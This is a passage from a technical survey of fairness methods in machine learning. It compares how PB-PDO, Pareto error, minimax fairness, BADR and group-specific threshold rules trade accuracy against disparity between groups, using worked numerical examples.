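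Kamani and colleagues ran PB-PDO ten times with different preferences and kept every undominated model along the way. With logistic regression on Adult, this produced more than 15,000 models that were undominated on the training losses. These models dominated almost all those from the reductions method, though this may be partly because the reductions method trained only 200 classifiers. When Kamani and colleagues replaced the losses with real error and disparity, many of PB-PDO's models became identical or dominated.

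### Which choices remain?

The definition gives many fairness problems the same form. A developer who invents a new measure can still use dominance to compare models, and can reuse the algorithm if the measure has a smooth version. The approach also works for several groups and for predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

But it doesn't help the developer choose a measure. One response is to put many measures on the list, as Rahman and colleagues do with their eight. They suggest varying the weights between two fairness measures to see how much improving one worsens the other. The comparison is informative, but each added objective is another way for a model to avoid being dominated. In the first section, candidate Q dominated R on error and the gap in approval rates. If R had the smaller gap in true positive rates, adding equal opportunity to the list would put R back on the frontier.

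The developer also has to choose a surrogate, and a poor one can change which models qualify, as happened with models M and N in the second section. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) compared two surrogates for a limit on unfairness. Models trained with an ordinary S-shaped curve far exceeded the limit, while those trained with a closer approximation to a step function almost met it. Yao and colleagues note that the steepest possible curve makes the gradients smaller and training harder, so it isn't always best.

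Someone must then choose a point on the frontier. PB-PDO lets people express this choice through preferences, but the numbers are hard to interpret. With an overall loss of 0.40 and the squared penalty, a preference ratio of 20 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 between the groups' losses. A gap of 0.02 requires a ratio of 2,000, and no finite ratio corresponds to exact equality. The gaps are also measured in training loss, so a bank would still have to calculate the resulting models' approval rates and errors before choosing one.

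## Can a model be efficient across groups and still optimise a chosen fairness measure?

Kamani and colleagues' definition uses the overall loss, so a model can count as efficient even if another model would serve every group better. Other researchers start from the group-error frontier, which excludes such models. That frontier usually contains many models, some of which treat groups very unequally, so the researchers need a rule for choosing one. They have tried comparing each group with its own best result, protecting the worst-off group and, most recently, minimising whichever fairness measure the developer prefers.

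### Measuring each group against its own best

Some groups' outcomes are much harder to predict than others'. Balashankar and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with possible heart problems. Several symptoms predicted a heart attack in white men, but only sweating did in Black men, and none did in white women. A classifier with equal accuracy for all three groups would have to be nearly useless for white men too.

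They therefore measured each group's Pareto error, its proportional shortfall from the best accuracy that any classifier achieves for that group:

ε = 1 − (group's accuracy) / (group's best accuracy)

They illustrated this with artificial data on two groups, a and b, and classifiers that differ only in their threshold. The Pareto errors below follow from the accuracies they reported.

| Classifier | Accuracy, a | Accuracy, b | Pareto error, a | Pareto error, b |
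|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 27.7% | 22.1% |
| Their choice | 0.71 | 0.63 | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Best for a | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0% | 28.6% |
| Best for b | 0.63 | 0.77 | 24.1% | 0% |

Their choice is better for both groups than equal accuracy. So is the classifier that is best for b, and its Pareto errors add up to only 24.1%, compared with 32.6% for their choice. They prefer theirs because the two groups' shortfalls are similar. Their rule is to take the efficient classifier whose Pareto errors have the lowest variance. In training, they minimise

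cross-entropy + λ × [α × (sum of Pareto errors) + (1 − α) × (variance of Pareto errors)]

The value of α matters a great deal. If we judge by the part in square brackets, their choice beats the best classifier for b only if α is below about 0.14.

The algorithm first trains a separate model for each group and records its accuracy as that group's best. It then trains one model for everyone with the loss above. If the joint model beats the recorded best for any group, the algorithm updates that record and trains again.

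Balashankar and colleagues' theorem states that the result is at least as accurate for every group as any classifier with equal accuracies. It assumes convexity, which their neural networks lack, and requires a quantity H to approach 1:

H = E[(t − h(X)) × (B(X) − A(X))]

Here h(X) is a person's probability of a positive outcome, t is the threshold, A(X) is the most accurate decision and B(X) is the decision under a fairness requirement. H is the average loss from the decisions changed to meet that requirement. If t is 0.5, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, refusing someone with a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.2. No change can give a loss above 0.5, so H cannot approach 1 at this threshold. The theorem still needs some condition of this kind, because if an equal-accuracy classifier is itself efficient, any classifier with different accuracies is worse for at least one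 group.

On Adult, the new loss gave the highest accuracy in all four groups, which the researchers defined by gender and race:

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| Penalty for unequal accuracy | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.806 | 0.778 |
| Adversarial training | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.780 |
| Penalty for Pareto error | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.797 |

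This advantage may come from a weak baseline. All four methods used a network with three hidden layers. When Balashankar and colleagues trained a network with one small hidden layer in the ordinary way, its accuracies were 0.929, 0.914, 0.849 and 0.809, about as good as the new method's best results. For both that network and another of intermediate size, the new loss gave every group lower accuracy than ordinary training did.

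The overall results on Adult also contain an error. The new method's reported overall accuracy is 0.678, which is impossible because it is lower than the accuracy of every group. The reported true and false positive rates are 0.170 and 0.165, which would make the predictions almost useless. The other methods' rates show the same pattern. Balashankar and colleagues also report that the total distance between the groups' accuracies and the overall accuracy is 0.250 for the new method, which implies an overall accuracy of about 0.82. The distance was 0.199 for ordinary training, so the new method made the groups' accuracies less equal.

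The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker. On German credit data, the new method was right 71.1% of the time, compared with about 69.5% for the two other fair methods and 74.9% for ordinary training. On heart attack data, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% and 83.7% for the other fair methods and 93.9% for ordinary training. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether accuracy could have been higher for any group.

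### Protecting the worst-off group

Martinez and colleagues chose a different point on the group-error frontier: the efficient classifier with the lowest loss for the worst-off group, which they call "minimax Pareto fair". With two groups, this is also the efficient classifier with the smallest gap between the best and worst group losses, but with three groups the two can differ. Suppose one efficient classifier has group losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.28, and another has 0.20, 0.32 and 0.22. The second has the smaller gap, 0.12 instead of 0.20, but the first is the minimax choice because its worst loss is lower.

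To find the minimax classifier, they search over weighted sums of the group losses,

μ₁L₁ + μ₂L₂ + … + μₛLₛ

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. They prove that varying the weights recovers every efficient classifier if the losses are convex in the predictions and the model class includes the average of any two of its classifiers. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best prediction for a given set of weights averages the groups' own probabilities. Suppose 80% of people with a certain credit history repay in group A and 50% in group B, and the history is equally common in both. Equal weights give a prediction of 0.65, and a weight of 0.75 on group B gives 0.575. The bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group to use this model.

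Their algorithm, APStar, trains a model with initial group weights and checks which groups have a loss at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far. It moves weight towards those groups and trains again, taking smaller steps if the worst loss stops improving. With two groups, equal initial weights and a step setting of one half, the first update changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75.

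The largest effect was on hospital data, where Martinez and colleagues used clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, the smallest with 0.4% of the patients. Because outcome was part of the grouping, the accuracy for a group of patients who died is the share of those deaths the model predicted.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Largest gap |
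|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto fair | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax classifier nearly quadrupled the worst group's accuracy but made 13 more mistakes per hundred patients overall. A hospital might accept this if missed deaths are much more harmful than false alarms, but overall accuracy is not part of the minimax rule.

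*Minimax Group Fairness* lets the developer control this trade-off by minimising overall error subject to a limit γ on every group's error. Its algorithm for the pure minimax problem trains a model on the weighted group errors in each round, then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), with step size η. The final randomised model mixes the models from all rounds equally. With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst error within ε of the lowest possible. For five groups and a precision of one percentage point, that is about 8,000 rounds. The corresponding bound for the version with a limit is about 250 billion, although it may need far fewer in practice. Both bounds assume that every round finds the exact minimum of the weighted error, which is realistic for linear regression but not for classification error.

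On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, *Minimax Group Fairness* reports a worst group error of about 0.325 for the minimax model. The method of Agarwal and colleagues, set to equalise error rates, gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39. Every group therefore had a lower error under the minimax model, at least on the training data.

The minimax rule also does not account for fairness measures other than the one it uses. Using logistic regression on the Adult dataset, Martinez and colleagues found that a classifier trained in the ordinary way was correct for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. Because men were the worse-off group, the minimax classifier raised their accuracy to 81.0%, while women's fell to 91.9%. Someone concerned that classifiers overlook high-earning women would want a different fairness measure.

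Applying the minimax rule directly to another measure can produce a trivial solution. For example, a model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero in every group. *Minimax Group Fairness* therefore limits the highest group false positive rate while minimising overall error. On COMPAS, the most accurate model had a highest group rate of about 0.37. Limiting that rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and reducing it to zero gave an overall error of 0.44.

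### Groups with different potential

A minimax rule can spend most of its effort on a group whose outcomes are largely random, because that group's loss stays high under every model. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead compare each group's progress with the progress it could make:

ρ = (baseline loss − actual loss) / (baseline loss − group's best loss)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. The method selects the model whose lowest ρ across groups is highest. If the model class includes the baseline, no group is worse off than under the baseline, because the baseline gives every group a ρ of zero.

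Pareto error has no such baseline, which makes poor results look better than they are. In Balashankar and colleagues' artificial example, the Pareto errors of their chosen classifier look similar for the two groups, at 14.5% and 18.2%. If guessing were right half the time, though, the classifier would achieve 64% of the possible improvement over guessing for group a, (0.71 − 0.50)/(0.83 − 0.50), and only 48% for group b.

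Han, Banerjee and Sun tested their rule on predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age could reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. An existing rule, minimax regret, minimises the largest absolute difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, which is worse than predicting the average. The new rule gave both groups 57%.

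The groups' possible improvements differed by more than a factor of two in 26% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and single feature. Models with many features may show less imbalance.

### Is a minimax model always efficient?

Martinez and colleagues restrict the choice to efficient models by definition. Later researchers usually drop that restriction and minimise the worst loss over all models. Tanji and colleagues state that the result is still efficient whenever the group losses are convex, but this is false. Take a model with one parameter w and the losses

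L₁(w) = 1 and L₂(w) = w²

Both losses are convex. The worst loss is 1 for every w between −1 and 1, so all these models are minimax. But w = 0 dominates the rest because it has the same loss for group 1 and a lower loss for group 2.

A bank's model could have a similar problem. If nobody in the worst-off group has ever had a credit card, the parameter for card debt doesn't affect that group's loss, so minimax training may leave it at a value that works poorly for everyone else.

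A minimax model is Pareto efficient if every group's loss is strictly convex. If another model v dominated a minimax model w, the model halfway between them would have a lower loss than w for every group. Its worst group loss would then also be lower, so w could not be minimax. Han, Banerjee and Sun prove more generally that weakly efficient points are efficient when the loss is strictly convex.

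Tanji and colleagues' experiments meet this condition because they add a ridge penalty, a small multiple of ‖w‖², to every group's loss. But the guarantee then applies to the losses with the penalty included. For example, if L₁(w) = 1 and L₂(w) = (w − 1)², adding a tiny multiple of w² to both makes w = 0 the only minimax model, and both original losses there are 1. The model w = 1 has original losses of 1 and 0, so it dominates the minimax model on the losses that matter to the groups.

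A better fix is to add a rule for ties. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the second-highest group error among the minimax models, then the third-highest, and so on. The limit-based version in *Minimax Group Fairness* also works. When γ is set to the lowest possible worst-group error, it picks the minimax model with the lowest overall error. No model can dominate this one, because a model that did would also meet the limit and have a lower overall error. In the last example, it chooses w = 1.

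A partial converse is true without convexity. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a weakly efficient model is minimax if its loss is the same for every group. If another model had a lower worst-group loss, it would have a lower loss for every group, so the first model would not be weakly efficient.

### How BADR chooses the weights

Tanji and colleagues wanted to choose from the group-error frontier using any fairness measure. Their method, Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation (BADR), solves two problems, one inside the other:

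- lower level: for given group weights λ, find the model w(λ) that minimises λ₁L₁(w) + … + λₛLₛ(w)
- upper level: find the weights λ that minimise U(w(λ)), where U is the developer's measure of unfairness

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The lower level keeps the model on the group-error frontier, and the upper level moves it along the frontier. The weights may differ between groups but not within a group, for example between repayers and defaulters. If they differed within a group, the lower level would no longer minimise a weighted sum of group losses, and the model might not be efficient.

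The difficulty is working out how a change in the weights affects unfairness, because it does so only through the trained model. Solving the lower level again for every small change would be slow. BADR-GD, the basic algorithm, instead takes one small step on each of three quantities per round:

w ← w − τ Σ λₐ∇Lₐ(w)

v ← v − ρ [∇U(w) + Σ λₐ∇²Lₐ(w) v]

λₐ ← λₐ − γ ∇Lₐ(w) · v, followed by a move to the nearest permitted weights

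The first step is ordinary training. In the second step, ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each loss curves. The vector v converges to a value for which ∇Lₐ(w) · v is the rate at which unfairness rises with group a's weight. The third step therefore takes weight from groups whose added weight makes the result less fair. The constants τ, ρ and γ set the step sizes.

Suppose a model has one parameter and two groups of equal size, with

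L₁(w) = w² and L₂(w) = (w − 2)² + 5

The 5 is the part of group 2's loss that no model can remove. For a weight λ₁ on group 1, the lower level gives w = 2(1 − λ₁), so equal weights give w = 1 and losses of 1 and 6. Let U be half the squared gap, ½(L₂ − L₁)². At w = 1, the gradient of U is −20 and the second derivative of the weighted loss is 2, so v converges to 10. The gradients of the two losses are 2 and −2. With γ = 0.01, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7. The lower level then moves towards w = 1.4, where the losses are 1.96 and 5.36 and the gap has fallen from 5 to 3.4.

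Unlike PDO, BADR doesn't get stuck when the groups' losses are equal, because its first step still improves the model. In the previous section's one-parameter example, PDO could end up near w = −3, but every choice of weights in BADR gives a w between 0 and 3. A weight of one third on group 1 gives w = 1, the efficient model with equal losses.

The convergence proof requires the weighted loss to be strongly convex, so that each set of weights has exactly one best model. A ridge penalty makes the loss strongly convex for linear and logistic regression, but it does not make a neural network's loss convex. The proof also assumes a limit on how fast unfairness can change with the parameters, however large they become. Several of the measures Tanji and colleagues use, such as squared differences in scores, break this assumption, although the violation may not matter if the parameters stay within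 a moderate range.

Under these assumptions, the average squared distance from the lower-level solution and the average squared slope at the upper level both shrink in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The second result means only that BADR approaches weights from which no small change would make the model fairer. Tanji and colleagues plotted unfairness against the weights for two groups and found several local minima, so the algorithm may miss the fairest model on the frontier. With two groups, a developer could avoid this by training a hundred models at evenly spaced weights and choosing the fairest, but with many groups there are too many combinations of weights to try.

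BADR-SGD uses random batches and caps the size of each change to the weights. Halving the error in its solution takes about sixteen times as much computation. The researchers' open-source software also includes a slower two-loop method, which ran out of memory on a laptop at 25,000 examples.

### Results on employment and other data

Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of choosing weights. They tested classification on 102 samples of US data about employment and travel to work, and regression on four datasets with ten random splits each. The groups were men and women. They measured unfairness in classification by how differently a model treats men and women with similar outcomes, and in regression by demographic parity. The table shows averages on test data, and lower is better in every column except accuracy.

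| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness, classification | Prediction error, regression | Unfairness, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.28% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.867 |
| Uniform weights | 76.37% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.097 |
| Balanced weights | 76.34% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.094 |
| Minimax | 76.33% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.073 |
| Fairest single-group model | 75.85% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.024 |

In classification, BADR reduced unfairness by 14% compared with uniform weights and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. In regression, its prediction error was about 2% higher. The reported spread across samples is about 0.10 for unfairness in classification, twice BADR's advantage over uniform weights. Much of that spread may reflect differences between the datasets, so a comparison within each dataset would better show how reliable the advantage is.

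The regression figures cannot be gaps in approval rates. For two groups, Tanji and colleagues' formula for demographic parity gives half the difference between the groups' rates, which is at most 0.5. Their smooth version adds (ln 2)/ρ, where ρ controls the smoothing, even when the rates are equal. The figures may therefore show which method was fairer but not how much the real gap shrank.

The same caution applies to the claim that BADR handles any fairness measure. BADR needs a measure with a gradient, so it replaces approval rates and true positive rates with averages of S-shaped functions. One of the seven measures in the software is called "disparate mistreatment", which Kamani and colleagues used for unequal error rates, but it is the square of Zafar and colleagues' covariance between group and score, a substitute for demographic parity.

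In a larger set of tests, Tanji and colleagues split the employment data by state, year and various groupings, and tried six fairness measures. BADR generally produced the fairest models on both training and test data. Minimax did nearly as well on the training data, but on the test data its models were sometimes much less fair by equal opportunity, demographic parity and the variance of group losses.

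All five methods in these comparisons choose models by weighting group losses. The experiments therefore show that BADR is good at choosing from the group-error frontier, but not whether a model trained with a fairness penalty could be fairer at the same accuracy.

### Inefficient in which sense?

Tanji and colleagues judge efficiency by group losses when they call penalised models inefficient. Such models can still be efficient in overall loss and disparity, as the second section explained. In the one-parameter example, minimising the overall loss plus 0.6 times the gap between the groups' losses gives w = 2.2.

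| Model | w | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Overall loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| BADR | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.6 | 2.2 | 4.84 | 5.04 | 4.94 | 0.20 |
| Equal losses | 2.25 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 0 |

BADR's model dominates the penalised one on group losses, but the penalised model has a smaller gap. For each of the four models in the table, no other value of w gives a lower overall loss without a larger gap, so all four are on the accuracy-disparity frontier. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) uses this sense of efficiency, with prediction error and unfairness as the two objectives, and connects the frontier to models trained with a fairness penalty.

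BADR can produce a model that is inefficient in this sense. Suppose models A and C from the second section have gaps in approval rates of 10 and 4 points. A third model, X, makes slightly more errors than A in each group but has a gap of only 1 point.

| Model | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Overall error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| C | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 4 points |
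| X | 11% | 21% | 16% | 1 point |

A dominates X on group errors, so BADR's approach rules X out and then prefers C to A for its smaller approval gap. Requiring efficiency across groups therefore leaves the developer with C, even though X has a lower overall error and a smaller approval gap. Whether the requirement is sensible here depends on whether reducing the approval gap by nine points, by choosing X over A, is worth one more mistake per hundred people in each group.

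Kamani and colleagues wanted models that are efficient in overall loss and unfairness, with a choice of trade-off between the two. BADR instead looks for the fairest model among those that are efficient in group losses, without considering overall accuracy separately. For a developer who considers efficiency across groups essential, BADR offers a stronger guarantee than PDO, because an exact solution to its lower-level problem is efficient in the training losses, not merely Pareto stationary. A developer who also wants to control overall accuracy could add the overall loss to the upper level, as an earlier method cited by Tanji and colleagues does.

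### Can BADR always reach parity?

In the one-parameter example, BADR cannot reduce the gap below 1. At w = 2 it already puts all the weight on group 2, and moving w past 2 would raise both groups' losses. Martinez and colleagues give a similar example with two groups whose outcomes are not equally predictable. No model on the group-error frontier has equal losses, and moving off the frontier to equalise them harms one group without helping the other. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether to do this.

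Parity can also be impossible on a measure other than loss. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the group-error frontier shrinks to a single set of group losses when either of two conditions holds. Either people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group, or the features reveal each person's group, so the model can make the best possible predictions for every group at once.

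Suppose a bank's model uses each applicant's group and predicts everyone's probability of repayment as well as the data allow. Changing BADR's group weights would then leave the predictions, and so the gap in approval rates, unchanged. BADR can change such a gap only when no single model can fit every group as well as possible, for example because a logistic regression has too few parameters. Making the model more flexible can therefore improve its predictions for every group while leaving BADR less room to improve fairness.

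A bank that must meet a fixed limit on the approval gap may need to use a penalty, a constraint or group-specific thresholds instead, and accept less accurate decisions for at least one group.

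## What does the best possible frontier look like?

A bank can close a gap in approval rates by setting a different threshold for each group, refusing some people at random or retraining its model with a penalty for the gap. To find out which method loses the least accuracy, theorists set aside the difficulties of training by assuming that the bank knows every applicant's true probability of repayment. If the bank may also use any decision rule, the resulting frontier is a limit that no model with the same features can exceed.

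### Why each group gets its own threshold

Let p be an applicant's probability of repayment. Approving the applicant instead of refusing adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions.

If the bank has to approve a fixed share of each group, it does best to approve the people with the highest probabilities of repayment. Suppose it approves someone at 0.6 and refuses someone at 0.7 in the same group. Swapping the two decisions would keep the approval rate the same and raise the expected number of correct decisions from 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The bank can always make such a swap unless its rule uses a single threshold in each group.

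The next step is to work out how far apart the thresholds should be. Let group A be the one with the higher approval rate, and let the bank minimise error + λ × gap. Groups A and B make up shares a and b of the N applicants. Approving one more person lowers the expected error by (2p − 1)/N. It also widens the gap by 1/(aN) if the person is in group A, or narrows it by 1/(bN) if they are in group B. The bank should therefore approve an applicant when

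group A: p > ½ + λ/(2a)

group B: p > ½ − λ/(2b)

If the two groups are the same size, the thresholds are ½ + λ and ½ − λ. If group A makes up 80% of applicants, group B's threshold moves four times as far from ½ as group A's, because each decision has a larger effect on the approval rate of a smaller group.

Equal opportunity also leads to a threshold for each group, but with a different formula. Only repayers count towards the true positive rate, so approving someone with a higher p raises it more. If m is the share of all applicants who are in group A and would repay, and n is the same share for group B, the bank should approve when p > 1/(2 − λ/m) in group A and p > 1/(2 + λ/n) in group B. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues proved that group-dependent thresholds are optimal under exact equal opportunity.

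### A worked example

Suppose two groups are the same size, with repayment probabilities spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank approves 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B.

If we raise group A's threshold to 0.5 + t and lower group B's to 0.5 − t, each change affects a share t/0.8 of the group, so each approval rate moves by 1.25t and the gap becomes 0.25 − 2.5t. The people affected have probabilities within t of one half, and changing their decisions reduces the expected number of correct decisions by an average of t per person. Accuracy therefore falls by t × t/0.8 = 1.25t², to 0.7125 − 1.25t².

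| t | Thresholds, A and B | Approved, A and B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 25 points | 71.25% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 12.5 points | 70.94% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 0 points | 70.00% |

Reaching parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, but the bank can close half the gap while losing about 0.31 points, a quarter as much. The first decisions to change are almost as likely to be wrong as right, so reversing them lowers accuracy only slightly. When the thresholds have moved by t, closing one more point of the gap lowers accuracy by t points, so closing the last point lowers it by about a tenth of a point.

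The bank could also reach parity by starting from a threshold of 0.5, then refusing a random fifth of the approved applicants in group A and approving a random fifth of the refused applicants in group B. That would lower accuracy by 6.25 points, five times as much as the previous method, because many of the reversed decisions would involve people with probabilities near 0 or 1.

Equal opportunity lowers accuracy less than demographic parity does here. With the original thresholds, the bank approves 78% of repayers in group A and 61% in group B. Thresholds of about 0.56 for A and 0.43 for B bring both rates to 71% and lower accuracy by about 0.56 points.

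### What makes the frontier steep?

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness, and what form the best classifiers take. They defined F(τ) as the smallest increase in error needed to reach fairness level τ. They proved that F is convex when the fairness measure is a difference between two rates, but the proof does not extend to the ratio of approval rates. A longer 2017 version, *The cost of fairness in classification*, contains the derivations.

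They also found what the increase consists of. If c is the ordinary threshold and the best fair rule is deterministic,

F = average of |p − c| over the population, counting only people whose decision changes

The weights on the two kinds of mistake add up to 1, so with c = ½ the ordinary error rate rises by twice this amount. In the worked example, parity changes the decision for 12.5% of people, who are on average 0.05 from the threshold. Twice the product is 0.0125, the same 1.25 points as before.

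The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on how many people are near the threshold. If the initial gap were 25 points but only half as many people had probabilities close to 0.5, the thresholds would have to move twice as far, to 0.7 and 0.3. Parity would then reduce accuracy by 2.5 points.

The best possible frontier also depends on how closely a person's likely outcome is tied to their group, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. In their example, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 has a positive outcome, and everyone with x above some value k belongs to the first group. If k is 0, group and outcome coincide, and a perfect classifier has the largest possible gap between the groups, 100 points. If k is 0.5, everyone in the first group still has a positive outcome, but so does a third of the second group, and the gap falls to 67 points. As k rises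 further, a developer can require more fairness before losing accuracy.

The frontier in that example is a straight line wherever there is a trade-off, because all the outcomes are certain and every changed decision therefore lowers accuracy by the same amount. When Menon and Williamson replaced the certain outcomes with probabilities that rose gradually with x, the frontier became curved. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* gives a similar account of the lost accuracy for a broader family of measures, in which fairness doesn't reduce accuracy if the adjustment it requires moves no one across the threshold.

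This was already much of a general theory. It concerned actual errors and disparities instead of surrogates, and covered partial as well as exact fairness, unequal weights on false positives and false negatives, and classifiers with or without access to group membership. A developer could apply it by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining their predictions with a formula. Changing λ required no retraining. On a German credit dataset, this method was competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit.

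Menon and Williamson's results covered only two groups, two possible outcomes, and measures based on demographic parity or equal opportunity. Menon and Williamson did not address equalized odds or positive predictive value, and they left the effects of finite data to future work. Even so, their work already provided part of the unified framework that Kamani and colleagues said was missing three years later.

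### When the best rule refuses the strongest candidates

Wilms and Heitz extended the theory to a much wider range of goals. Each combination of decision and outcome has one value for the decision-maker and another for the person affected. The decision-maker's values only have to make the correct decision better than the incorrect one for each outcome. The values for the people affected can be anything, so a decision may help some of them and harm others.

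A group's result is the average value to its members, taken over all of them or only those with a given outcome or decision. Depending on how values are assigned, this average can equal the approval rate, the true or false positive rate, or the positive predictive value. A fairness score then combines the groups' averages. The framework covers egalitarian and Rawlsian scores, as well as those of prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for a disadvantaged group, and sufficientarians, who want every group to reach some minimum.

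Their theorem states that every efficient rule uses a deterministic threshold on p for each group, at any level of fairness. Surprisingly, some of these are upper thresholds, which favour the people with the lowest probabilities.

In their medical example, a treatment saves patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who don't. For a patient with probability p of having the disease, the expected benefit of treatment is 2p − 1. The hospital values a correct treatment at 1 and an incorrect one at −0.5, so its expected gain is 1.5p − 0.5, and it would normally treat everyone whose p is above one third. The disparity is the difference between the groups' average benefits.

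The hospital can shrink this disparity by raising the worse-off group's threshold towards one half, because patients with p between one third and one half lose more from treatment than they gain. It can also reduce the benefit to the better-off group, and it loses least by treating patients who probably don't have the disease. Treating someone with p = 0.2 lowers the group's total benefit by 0.6, while the hospital loses only 0.2.

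Once the hospital treats everyone in the better-off group, it can lower the group's benefit further only by refusing people. If it refuses five patients with p = 0.6, the total benefit falls by 1 and the hospital loses 2. If it refuses one patient who certainly has the disease, the total benefit falls by the same amount and the hospital loses only 1. The efficient rule therefore starts by refusing the patients who need treatment most.

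In Wilms and Heitz's artificial population, this reversal begins when the disparity falls to 0.18, and most of the frontier has a smaller disparity than that. At 0.18, the rule treats everyone in one group and only patients above a threshold of 0.42 in the other. A developer who considered only ordinary lower-bound thresholds would get a worse frontier by these measures, although few doctors would accept the better one.

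Upper thresholds are never efficient for approval rates, because every approval adds the same amount to the rate. They can be efficient when a decision is expected to help some people and harm others. They can also be efficient for positive predictive value. If 60% of a group would repay, approving the whole group gives a value of 0.6, and the bank can lower it to 0.5 only by rejecting some of its best applicants.

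The word "deterministic" needs a qualification. Wilms and Heitz's proof divides people into narrow ranges of p, allows a random decision in the range that contains the threshold, and then narrows the ranges indefinitely. This works if probabilities are spread continuously. But suppose there are two equal groups, with everyone in group A at 0.6 and everyone in group B at 0.4. A deterministic threshold must then approve everyone in a group or nobody. Approving a random half of group A and nobody in group B gives a gap of 50 points and an accuracy of 55%, while any deterministic threshold rule with a gap that small has an accuracy of 50%. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) includes randomisation at the thresholds to allow for such cases.

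Another exception arises when the decision-maker wants accuracy and the disparity is the gap in error rates between groups. To match the error rate of a group with less predictable outcomes, the bank has to make extra mistakes in the other group. A given number of extra mistakes reduces accuracy by the same amount however the bank makes them, so random mistakes are as efficient as a shifted threshold. The frontier stays in the same place, but not every rule on it is a threshold rule.

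Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that their theorem handles only one fairness score at a time. It therefore excludes equalized odds, which compares two rates. The theorem also assumes that a decision has the same value for all members of a group who have the same outcome.

### When can raising both groups' errors be justified?

Liang and colleagues, who introduced the combined frontier of group errors and the gap between them, found that one property of a model's inputs determines the frontier's general shape. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the work in 2026, with Kyohei Okumura as a fourth author.

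Checking this property requires finding the rule with the lowest error for group 1 and the rule with the lowest error for group 2. The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules, and group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best rule. The errors in this table are invented.

| Inputs | Errors under group 1's best rule | Errors under group 2's best rule |
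|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced | 10% and 20% | 20% and 10% |
| Group-skewed | 10% and 25% | 14% and 20% |

With the balanced inputs, a developer who chooses between the two rules at random gets an error of 15% in each group. The developer can therefore equalize the errors without making both groups worse off than necessary. With the skewed inputs, group 2's error is at least six points higher than group 1's under either rule or any mixture of them. To narrow the gap further, the developer must leave the group-error frontier and raise group 1's error by more than group 2's, for example to 21% and 23%.

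Liang and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the inputs are group-balanced, the combined frontier is the same as the group-error frontier. If they are group-skewed, the combined frontier also includes a stretch where both groups' errors rise as the gap narrows. Liang and colleagues conclude that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. By "justified" they mean that someone who cares about both accuracy and the gap could reasonably choose it, which leaves room for others to reject it.

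Inputs can be skewed because they are more informative about one group. For example, richer patients may have more complete medical records. Inputs can also be skewed when group membership adds nothing to the prediction and the same rule is best for both groups. One group may still have more errors because more of its members have features that leave the outcome uncertain. A developer who is not allowed to use group membership can then narrow the gap only by making worse decisions for both groups.

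Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two medical datasets. The first, with 48,784 patients, was used to predict who would have more than six chronic illnesses in the following year. The best rule for Black patients had error rates of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The best rule for white patients had error rates of 4.9% and 1.8%, respectively. Both rules were more accurate for white patients, so the inputs are skewed, and a test for skew was highly significant.

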